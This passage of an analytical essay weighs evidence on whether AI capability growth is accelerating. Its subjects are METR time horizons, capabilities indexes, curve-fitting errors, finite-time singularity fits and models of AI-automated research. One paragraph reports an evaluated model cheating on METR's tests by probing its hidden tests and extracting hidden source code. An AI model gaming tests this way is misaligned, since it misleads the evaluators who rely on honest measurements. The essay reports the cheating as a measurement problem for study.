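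| Capabilities index | Depends on the statistical model | Many public models on the ECI, few on the AECI | Dramatic acceleration | As long as new benchmarks appear |
| AISI cyber task length | Hours of expert work | Fewer tasks, one field | Cyber attacks | Until the long tasks run out |
| Claude-led research share | Percentage of projects or work, as rated by models | Few, all from 2026 | Automated AI research | None above 100% |

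### The y-axis objection

The shape of an inverse-rate plot depends on the spacing of the scale used to measure progress. Benchmark scores, unlike distances in millimetres, may only rank models. If so, any rescaling that preserves the ranking fits the evidence as well as the original scale does, and such rescaling can create or remove acceleration.

A made-up index rises by 10 points a year. One column below replaces each score s with 1,000/(150 − s), which stretches the top of the scale. Another replaces s with 10·√(s − 100), which compresses the top.

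| Year | Original score | Stretched | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 25 | 32 |
| 2 | 120 | 33 | 45 |
| 3 | 130 | 50 | 55 |
| 4 | 140 | 100 | 63 |
| 5 | 150 | infinite | 71 |

All three columns rank the models in the same order. The original shows steady progress, and the compressed version shows a slowdown. On the stretched version, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero in year 5. That date comes entirely from the number 150 in the formula, and changing 150 to 160 would move the date to year 6.

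A forecaster who knows where a threshold falls in a ranking of models can tell from the ranking alone whether a model has passed it. Extrapolating a trend also requires knowing how far apart the models are. These distances matter most when the threshold is defined as progress "twice as fast", because that comparison is valid only if a point gained this year represents the same improvement as a point gained three years ago.

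Capabilities indexes do have a rule for setting distances. Epoch AI's index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a set to 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. The computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together.

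The S-shaped formula is an assumption, and another S-curve with longer or shorter tails might fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. That change might remove a moderate bend in the trend, though the broad rise would remain. Benchmark designers also write new tests to separate the models of the day. The fit can correct for a new test being harder or better at separating models than the old ones, but only if every benchmark follows the same basic curve.

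### Hours as a natural unit

Time horizons partly address this objection. An hour of skilled work has a meaning outside the test, and it does not depend on which models took the test or on a formula for spacing them. Readers will roughly understand a forecast of when models will complete tasks that take a person a month, but not a forecast of when they will reach 160 points on an index.

Choosing a natural unit doesn't settle what counts as an equal step. Early in 2026, Anthropic's models went from a horizon of five hours to one of twelve, which added more hours than all earlier progress combined but was only about one and a quarter doublings. METR's chart uses doublings, which is sensible if each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty for AI. This is not always true, because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The existing tasks go up to about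 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship to stay regular beyond that.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly from which tasks it solved, on a scale not measured in hours. After a simple rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from METR's method. They matched those horizons more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons did. So METR's chart may be largely a capabilities index labeled in hours. That would make it a decent record of progress, but the label "16 hours" would mean less than it seems to.

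*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the straight trend on METR's chart comes almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. This is partly right, because if a test suite has similar numbers of tasks at each doubling of length, a model that solves a few more tasks than its predecessor will gain about one doubling. But the fit does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so it cannot determine how fast the doublings come. Their steady pace reflects models solving more tasks at a steady rate.

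The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's January 2026 revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, though the two versions did not include exactly the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who combined old and new estimates without noticing the revision would see an acceleration partly caused by the change in tasks.

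The human times are also less reliable than they appear. METR could not get valid timings for 29% of its tasks and used expert estimates instead. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. That increase alone would not change the shape of the trend, but a bias that grew with task length could. For instance, if METR's stronger contractors did the harder tasks, their times would understate how long those tasks take an average professional. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

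The largest gap is between test tasks and ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times start without background knowledge. METR compares an 8-hour horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time, not what an experienced employee who knows the project could do. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

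Company data support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from capabilities-index scores, with internal OpenAI and Google figures for the length of tasks their models complete 80% of the time. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, a gap of a little over five doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a threshold stated in hours of real company work would arrive about a year and a half after the benchmark passed the same number of hours. The delay would be longer if the gap keeps widening, as Naam finds it has. Part of the gap may come from converting index scores into horizons, because Naam uses these estimates rather than METR's own measurements of those models.

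### Running out of long tasks

METR built its scale around tasks that people could finish in a working day, and by early 2026 the best models were close to the top of it. The January revision raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even this enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

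On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A forecaster could safely conclude that the best models had reached the limit of what those tasks could reliably measure, but could not tell how far beyond it they were or how quickly they were improving.

Saturation is especially dangerous for a forecast that looks for runaway growth. Imagine a simplified version of METR's fit in which halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. The horizon then equals the length of any task multiplied by the model's odds of solving it. A model that solves half of all 16-hour tasks has even odds, so its horizon is 16 hours. Suppose each new model solves another 10% of those tasks:

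| Success on 16-hour tasks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 24 hours |
| 70% | 37 hours |
| 80% | 64 hours |
| 90% | 144 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

The success rate rises steadily, but the horizon follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite when the model solves the last task. If models came out at regular intervals, a plot of the doubling time would point to the finite date when the test ran out of unsolved tasks. METR's actual fit uses tasks of every length and is less extreme, but near the ceiling it also depends on a few failures and an assumed curve. Someone looking for an approaching runaway should leave out readings near the ceiling, even though they are the most recent and would influence the date most.

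Cheating made the longest time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) began a time-horizon evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model used an intermediate submission to expose information about the hidden tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Counting them as successes rather than failures gives a longer horizon for the same model. If cheating becomes more common in successive models, either rule could also distort the trend.

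METR's update of November 2026 added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, which made the latest readings of about a working week possible. The readings now have some room to rise again, but the new tasks also create a break in the series. The January revision shows how much a new set of tasks can change the estimated pace. In their title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

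The update also added more open-ended tasks, where the results were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. They found none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like these, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

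Choosing a research direction is one of these hard-to-check tasks, and an AI that could do it well would come much closer to automating AI research than one that only completes long programming tasks. But the ratings "clearly below" and "borderline above" only give an order, with no measured distance between them, so a trend can't be extrapolated from them. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

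## Testing whether progress is accelerating, and along which curve

A steep rise in a measurement series could be a steady exponential, a one-off speed-up, a hyperbola or the early part of an S-curve. Only the hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite date. The four are easier to tell apart by their doubling times than by their levels. The table gives doubling times in months for four made-up series of time horizons. The last is an S-curve, which starts out almost exponential and then slows towards a ceiling.

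| Year | Steady exponential | One-off speed-up | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 42 |

In year 2, the one-off speed-up and the hyperbola have the same doubling time, half its starting value. The year 3 reading distinguishes them, but by then the hyperbola is only a year from the date when it goes to infinity.

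Real doubling times are much noisier, because forecasters have to estimate them from a few models released months apart. Researchers therefore usually fit whole curves to the series and check which one predicts best.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI ran a test of this kind in April 2026 on four measures of progress: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI first took the logarithm of the time horizons so that steady doubling would appear as a straight line, like a steady gain in points on an index.

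It then fitted eight formulas to each series, with y as the score and t as time:

| Curve | Formula | Finite-time date |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | No |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | No |
| Bent line | One line, or two that meet where the data suggest | No |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | No |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | No |
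| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p | No |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | No |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Yes, t₀ |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

A flexible curve can match any data used to fit it, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data left out of the fitting. For its capabilities index, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors for later models. It then added the next model to the fitting data, refitted every curve and measured the errors again, repeating these steps to the end of the series. This method is called expanding-window validation. The main score was the average size of the errors over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

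Epoch AI repeated the test on four versions of the data. One version filled in the days between record-setting releases, because otherwise a burst of releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI also removed observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. The best predictor across those three was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML. That benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not trained much for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data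 from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The reasoning split relied partly on hindsight. The earliest cutoffs in the test fall before the release of o1-preview, when no forecaster would have known to draw a second line. The test is good evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change.

Epoch AI's list also leaves out the curve that a straight inverse-rate plot assumes. If the inverse rate of an index falls in a straight line, the rate is b/(t_f − t), and adding up the gains gives

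y = a − b·ln(t_f − t)

An ordinary hyperbola in time horizons takes the same form on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's hyperbola climbs more steeply, at a rate of b/(t₀ − t)², which corresponds to α = 1.5 in the landslide law. The test compares only this finite-time curve with seven others, so a forecaster who prefers the gentler curve would have to add it and rerun the comparison.

### A faster pace without a finish date

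A shift from one straight line to a steeper one can easily seem to give a finite-time date, although it gives none. Suppose an index gains 10 points a year through 2024 and 25 points a year from January 2025. The inverse rate is 0.10 years per point in the middle of 2024 and 0.04 in the middle of 2025, and a line through those two values reaches zero around March 2026. In March, however, the index is still gaining 25 points a year, so the inverse rate is still 0.04 and a line through the latest readings is flat. Rain at Veslemannen created the same false impression over a couple of days.

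AI progress may since have sped up a second time. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public evidence is more limited. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They add that this is "just one data point".

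A series of speed-ups can produce hyperbolic growth, but only if they come at shrinking intervals. When the inverse rate falls in a straight line, the pace doubles each time the time left until it reaches zero halves. If two doublings of the pace come 20 months apart, the next has to come 10 months later and the one after that 5 months later. If they keep coming every 20 months, growth is superexponential but doesn't become infinite at any finite date. Two speed-ups have only one interval between them, so the recent pair can't show whether the intervals are shrinking.

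### The hyperbola that won unfairly

In August 2025, shortly after METR published its result for GPT-5, a user of the forum LessWrong fitted the hyperbola H = C/(t_f − t)^q to METR's time horizons. It appeared to match the data far better than an exponential. The finite-time date depended on the value of q:

| q | Finite-time date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | Passed |
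| 2 | 6 May 2026 | Passed |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | Passed |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | Still to come |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | Still to come |

The user thought q should be no higher than 3, partly because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1. All three dates in that range have passed, and Kinniment and colleagues still measured a finite horizon of about a working week in November 2026.

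Another user, gjm, found the mistake in the published code. The program fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. It then compared the two curves by their squared errors on the original scale, although only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise those errors.

Fitting a curve to raw horizons weights errors very differently from fitting it to their logarithms. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both a model with a 2-minute horizon and one with a 2-hour horizon. On a logarithmic scale, these errors count equally. On the original scale, the first is 0.4 minutes and the second is 24 minutes, so after squaring, the second counts 3,600 times as much. A curve fitted to raw horizons will therefore mostly follow the last few models, while a curve fitted to logarithms will give the early models equal weight and may miss the latest by a wide margin.

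The exponential's total squared error was 1.29 in the original comparison, against 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. When gjm fitted the exponential to the raw horizons as well, its error fell to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit better when gjm fitted both curves to logarithms. The original poster accepted the correction and added a notice to the post.

The fit in the original results had also kept improving until q reached about 40, which was a second warning. When q is large and t_f is far away, a hyperbola is nearly an exponential, since (1 − t/t_f)^(−q) is then close to e^(q·t/t_f). The better-fitting hyperbolas were therefore closer to the exponential they were supposed to beat. Each extra unit of q also moved the date about six months later, so the early dates came largely from the decision to keep q small. At q = 40, the date would have been somewhere in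 the 2040s.

Time horizons are better analyzed on a logarithmic scale because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so a 20% error is about as likely for a weak model as for a strong one. On the raw scale, the newest and least certain measurements almost entirely determine the fitted curve.

### How much of the bend is real

METR compared curves in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considers an S-curve a poor choice because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so without a visible slowdown, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

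The original comparison includes few reasoning models, and later data are more compatible with other curves. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. It fits four curves to the growth in ability: a straight line (exponential growth in time horizons), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. All four fit about equally well, but the straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work in July 2032 on average, the quadratic reaches it in December 2029, and the S-curve almost never does.

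The reanalysis also fitted a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. This kind of statistical model starts with a range of dates the analyst considers plausible and uses the data to narrow it. In this case the data hardly changed the range, so any date taken from the fit would mostly reflect the analyst's starting assumption.

In a reply, Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, also fitted a line with a single bend. The fit put the bend in early 2024, with ability rising more than seven times as fast afterward. But the bent line predicted only slightly better than a straight one, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". The bend also came several months before the first reasoning model, which is some evidence against the idea that reasoning training caused the whole speed-up.

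Changes in measurement can also alter the shape of the trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 shortened but the one since 2019 hardly changed. The recent pace rose from 1.2 to 1.5 times the long-run pace, mostly because the test had changed. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake that had raised the horizons of recent models more than those of early ones. Correcting it lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at the latest pace. This error was all at the end of the curve, where it would look most like acceleration.

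The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks could also explain some of the bend. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet around 50 minutes in early 2025, so the best models crossed that easy stretch just when the trend seemed to steepen. If this were the whole explanation, doublings should have slowed again once horizons passed 30 minutes. They did not, which suggests that at least part of the speed-up is real.

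### Hilton's case against extrapolating the bend

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, accepts that progress sped up but thinks it unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's data more than about 5% weight. When he wrote in 2025, the latest year's trend was clearly steeper than the five-year trend, but he rejects the superexponential forecast's assumption that the trend will keep getting steeper at a similar rate.

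The main reason is that the recent models were the first to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Developers could increase the computing power for it very quickly because they started from a low level. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of the total cost, spending on it can grow only as fast as the rest of the budget, and the trend should fall back towards its earlier slope. A new technique might cause another burst, but the shape of the current one can't be used to predict when.

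Hilton also has a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. A model gets feedback half as often on a task twice as long, so training it to do that task should take roughly twice the computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, time horizons should too. Hilton thinks AI that speeds up AI research is fairly likely to break this pattern eventually, but considered the effect too small to show up in the 2025 data.

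A forecaster from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, mostly agreed with Hilton about the data, but the group had included a superexponential curve for conceptual reasons. The forecaster argued that going from 1-hour tasks to 10-hour tasks requires new skills in planning and catching errors, but someone who can make steady progress for a million years needs hardly any new skill to continue for ten million. If so, each doubling should be easier than the last. Hilton doubts this, because combining the results of ten million-year projects might be very hard. Neither side has data on tasks anywhere near that long, so METR's chart can't settle the disagreement.

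Hilton instead proposes an exponential whose slope depends on how far ahead the forecast looks, using the last year's data for a forecast one year ahead and the last five years' data for five years ahead. How well this would have worked depends on how much data counts as recent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks. From there, the trend since 2023, 131 days per doubling, gives about 43 hours in late November 2026, close to the working week that METR reported. The trend since 2024, 89 days per doubling, is nearer to Hilton's one-year rule but gives about 140 hours, far too high. Neither comparison is exact, since METR changed its tasks in between. Growth has not yet returned to the old long-run trend. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, whereas the trend since 2019 was about seven months when METR first published it.

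### The S-curve that did not flatten

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that AI progress is slowing in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the S-curve to raw horizons, while METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms, so the comparison repeats the mistake from LessWrong. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable.

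Later measurements give a better test. An S-curve of this type is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes on the original tasks, so the ceiling is at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, was already at about five hours when METR added it to its chart in December 2025. On the revised tasks, the ceiling would be around seven hours. A month after the paper, Cotra reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the margin of error extended down to 5.3 hours. The readings of about 40 hours in late 2026 leave little doubt that the curve was wrong.

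The paper also has a more interesting model, in which a time horizon is the product of two abilities:

horizon = c₁ × base ability × (1 + c₂ × reasoning ability)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and each ability follows its own S-curve. Because the two abilities are multiplied, better reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability has levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove that a simplified version, which multiplies several evenly spaced S-curves, keeps growing quickly until the last inflection point and then flattens. On this view, METR's straight line came from separate breakthroughs that happened to overlap.

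In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then falls below it. Measured horizons instead rose above the exponential. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes gives about 16 hours in November 2026, and the measured figure was more than twice that.

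This doesn't refute the idea of overlapping S-curves. Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived, and they offered their model as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast. Another S-curve beginning in 2026 could explain the continued growth, but if curves can be added this way, the model can fit almost any continued growth after the fact. To get a date from it, a forecaster has to know when breakthroughs will stop.

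### A date from counting papers

Pedersen's tongue-in-cheek *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) looks for the date of a finite-time singularity in five other series: scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU, tokens (pieces of text) per dollar, intervals between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of papers on emergence (abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow).

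The method in Pedersen's essay can help show whether a series bends towards a finite date. Pedersen picks a date, fits the best hyperbola that goes to infinity on that date, and records how well it matches the series, then repeats this with later dates. If the series does bend towards a finite date, the match should be best at that date and get worse on either side. If the series is straight, the best match will be at the latest date the program was allowed to try, because a short piece of a hyperbola looks more like a straight line the further away its date is.

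Only one of the five series, papers on emergence, favoured a finite date, which was in 2034. Pedersen concludes, half seriously, that it is human excitement about AI that is growing hyperbolically. Correcting three MMLU scores that a reader had identified as wrong left the date unchanged to the millisecond, because MMLU had no influence on it.

The result should not count for much even as a forecast of papers. A date could easily turn up in one series out of five by chance, and the earthquake researchers who searched for accelerating patterns showed how misleading such a search can be. Two of the capability series were unsuitable for the test. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and the Copilot series has only two data points, which a hyperbola with two adjustable constants will always fit exactly. The failure to find a date in the other series is therefore weak evidence against hyperbolic progress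 in AI.

### A test that a hyperbola could fail

A fair test for time horizons needs only a few steps:

1. Put all horizons on a logarithmic scale, leave out readings near the top of the test, and don't mix old and new versions of the tasks.
2. Fit a single exponential, an exponential with one change of pace, an S-curve and a hyperbola, all by the same measure of error.
3. Hide the latest six months or more of data during fitting, and compare how well each curve predicts them. Repeat with earlier cutoffs.
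4. Move the hyperbola's finite-time date across a wide range. If the fit keeps improving towards the far end, report no date.
5. Before the next models come out, write down a result that would make you abandon the hyperbola.

The last step takes patience. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and someone proposes a hyperbola that becomes infinite in November 2028. Its q would be about 4.6. The forecasts then run as follows:

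| Date | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| May 2027 | 127 hours | 151 hours |
| November 2027 | 403 hours | 984 hours |
| May 2028 | 1,280 hours | about 24,000 hours |

In May 2027 the two forecasts differ by 19%, about the size of the modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, so no single measurement could distinguish them. By November 2027 the hyperbolic forecast is 2.4 times higher than the other. A forecaster might decide in advance to drop the hyperbolic forecast if several leading models all scored below 600 hours on tasks long enough to test them.

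## Whether AI-assisted research can produce a finite-time curve

The measurements so far fit several curves, so the case for a hyperbola depends partly on whether there is a mechanism that would produce one. Cracks in rock grow faster as they lengthen, and AI progress could have a similar feedback loop if better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. By late 2026 AI companies were using their models heavily for such research, but the loop may be too weak to produce a curve that rises without limit by a finite date.

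### A small model of the loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which models that get better and faster at research enlarge a company's effective research workforce, which then builds better models. The loop can run quickly in software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to reach a data centre.

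A standard economic model of innovation makes this precise. Write S for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. Let L be research labour and K the computing power available for experiments. Then

dS/dt = c·L^a·K^b·S^(1−β)

where c is a positive constant, and a and b measure how much labour and computing power contribute. If a is 0.5, a company needs four times the labour to double its research output. A value of β (beta) above zero means that ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% gain in efficiency takes more work than the last.

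Suppose first that people do all the research and K is fixed. For S to grow at a steady percentage rate, L^a has to grow as fast as S^β. If a/β is 1.5 and the company's workforce grows by 10% a year, S grows by about 15% a year. This growth is exponential, and it lasts only as long as the workforce keeps growing by 10% a year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to S. With computing power still fixed, the equation becomes

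dS/dt = k·S^(1+a−β)

where k is another constant. This is Fukuzono's landslide law with S in place of velocity and α equal to 1 + a − β. There is a finite-time date if a is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio r = a/β is above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same condition for a version without a separate term for experiments.

If labour increases by 1 per cent, S can rise by r per cent, where r is the ratio, before the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows progress to its old pace. When AI supplies the labour, that rise in S also increases labour by r per cent. If r is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

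The table shows the months each doubling of S would take if the first took a year and a were 0.6.

| Doubling | β = 0.3 (r = 2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.9 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Finite-time date | After 64 months | None | None |

Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

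The estimates are very uncertain, and they may not apply to AI labour alone. If they describe the combined effect of growing labour and computing power, and labour accounts for half of that effect, then r for labour alone is 0.6 to 0.95. Growth would then slow down, even with AI doing all the work.

### Tasks that AI can't do and loops that take time

The model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore derives two conditions for a runaway. AI has to get cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues found no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

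Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In programming and mathematics, models can partly make up for this by learning from their own attempts, but progress in biology may depend more on slow and costly real-world experiments.

The equation also lets each improvement help with the next one immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead models separate trips around the loop, each taking some amount of time, called the generation time. If the first trip takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many trips fit into 24 months, and S can become infinite on that date. But if every trip takes at least three months, only a finite number fit before any given date, so S stays finite no matter how much each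 trip adds.

A finite-time date therefore exists only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time will keep shrinking all the way to zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and the fast cycles of improvement probably run out of gains unless the slow ones also progress. Large training runs can take three months or more, though companies can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

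Ord considers it plausible that growth will start as an exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the loop. It would settle into a faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. On an inverse-rate plot of a capabilities index, the line would fall for a while and then go flat before reaching zero. A forecaster who extended the line while it was falling would wrongly predict that it would reach zero at a finite time.

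Such a line could still help date a capability threshold. As Ord points out, a hyperbola that fits only briefly can still cover a very large range of capability. The forecast works if the model crosses the threshold before the loop reaches its shortest possible length.

Time horizons can also become infinite without a feedback loop from AI-assisted research, if a model solves every task in the test. Ord notes that such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

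### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Over eleven weeks from mid-August to late October 2026, a small team from METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

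METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's capabilities index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz reports that the figure was about 1.7 without the latest internal models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The 1.4 figure may mean that Anthropic sped up more than its competitors, or that relying on a few models from one company exaggerates the change.

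For the feedback model, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its exact size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

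Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the stated aim was to protect information that could help other AI developers. The published index gives some support for the 1.9, but the reasons for the 80% and the analysis of bottlenecks are redacted. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

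The assessment is still the best evidence that the loop has begun to affect the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the result didn't just confirm the team's forecast. But most of the benchmarks have clear right answers, so the result may not extend to less well-defined work. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop will keep getting stronger.

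### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted material, argues in three steps that researchers must work much more than twice as fast for the pace of progress to double.

1. Overall progress comes from more training compute and from better software. AI has sped up only the software, so software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If each used to contribute half, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra works with a range of two to three.
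2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that a and b are both 0.5, and experimental compute has not sped up. Labour then has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A fixed increase in labour would therefore give a burst of progress that fades, and AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is about tenfold.

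A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher in effect gets ten working days for every calendar day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure, but people may judge their own productivity poorly without a comparison.

Other estimates are lower. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely.

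The second step of Cotra's argument is especially sensitive to its assumptions. The table repeats the first two steps for different speed-ups of the index and different values of a, the exponent on labour. The calculations assume that compute and software previously contributed equally and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Speed-up of the index | Labour speed-up if a = 0.7 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.3 |
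|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
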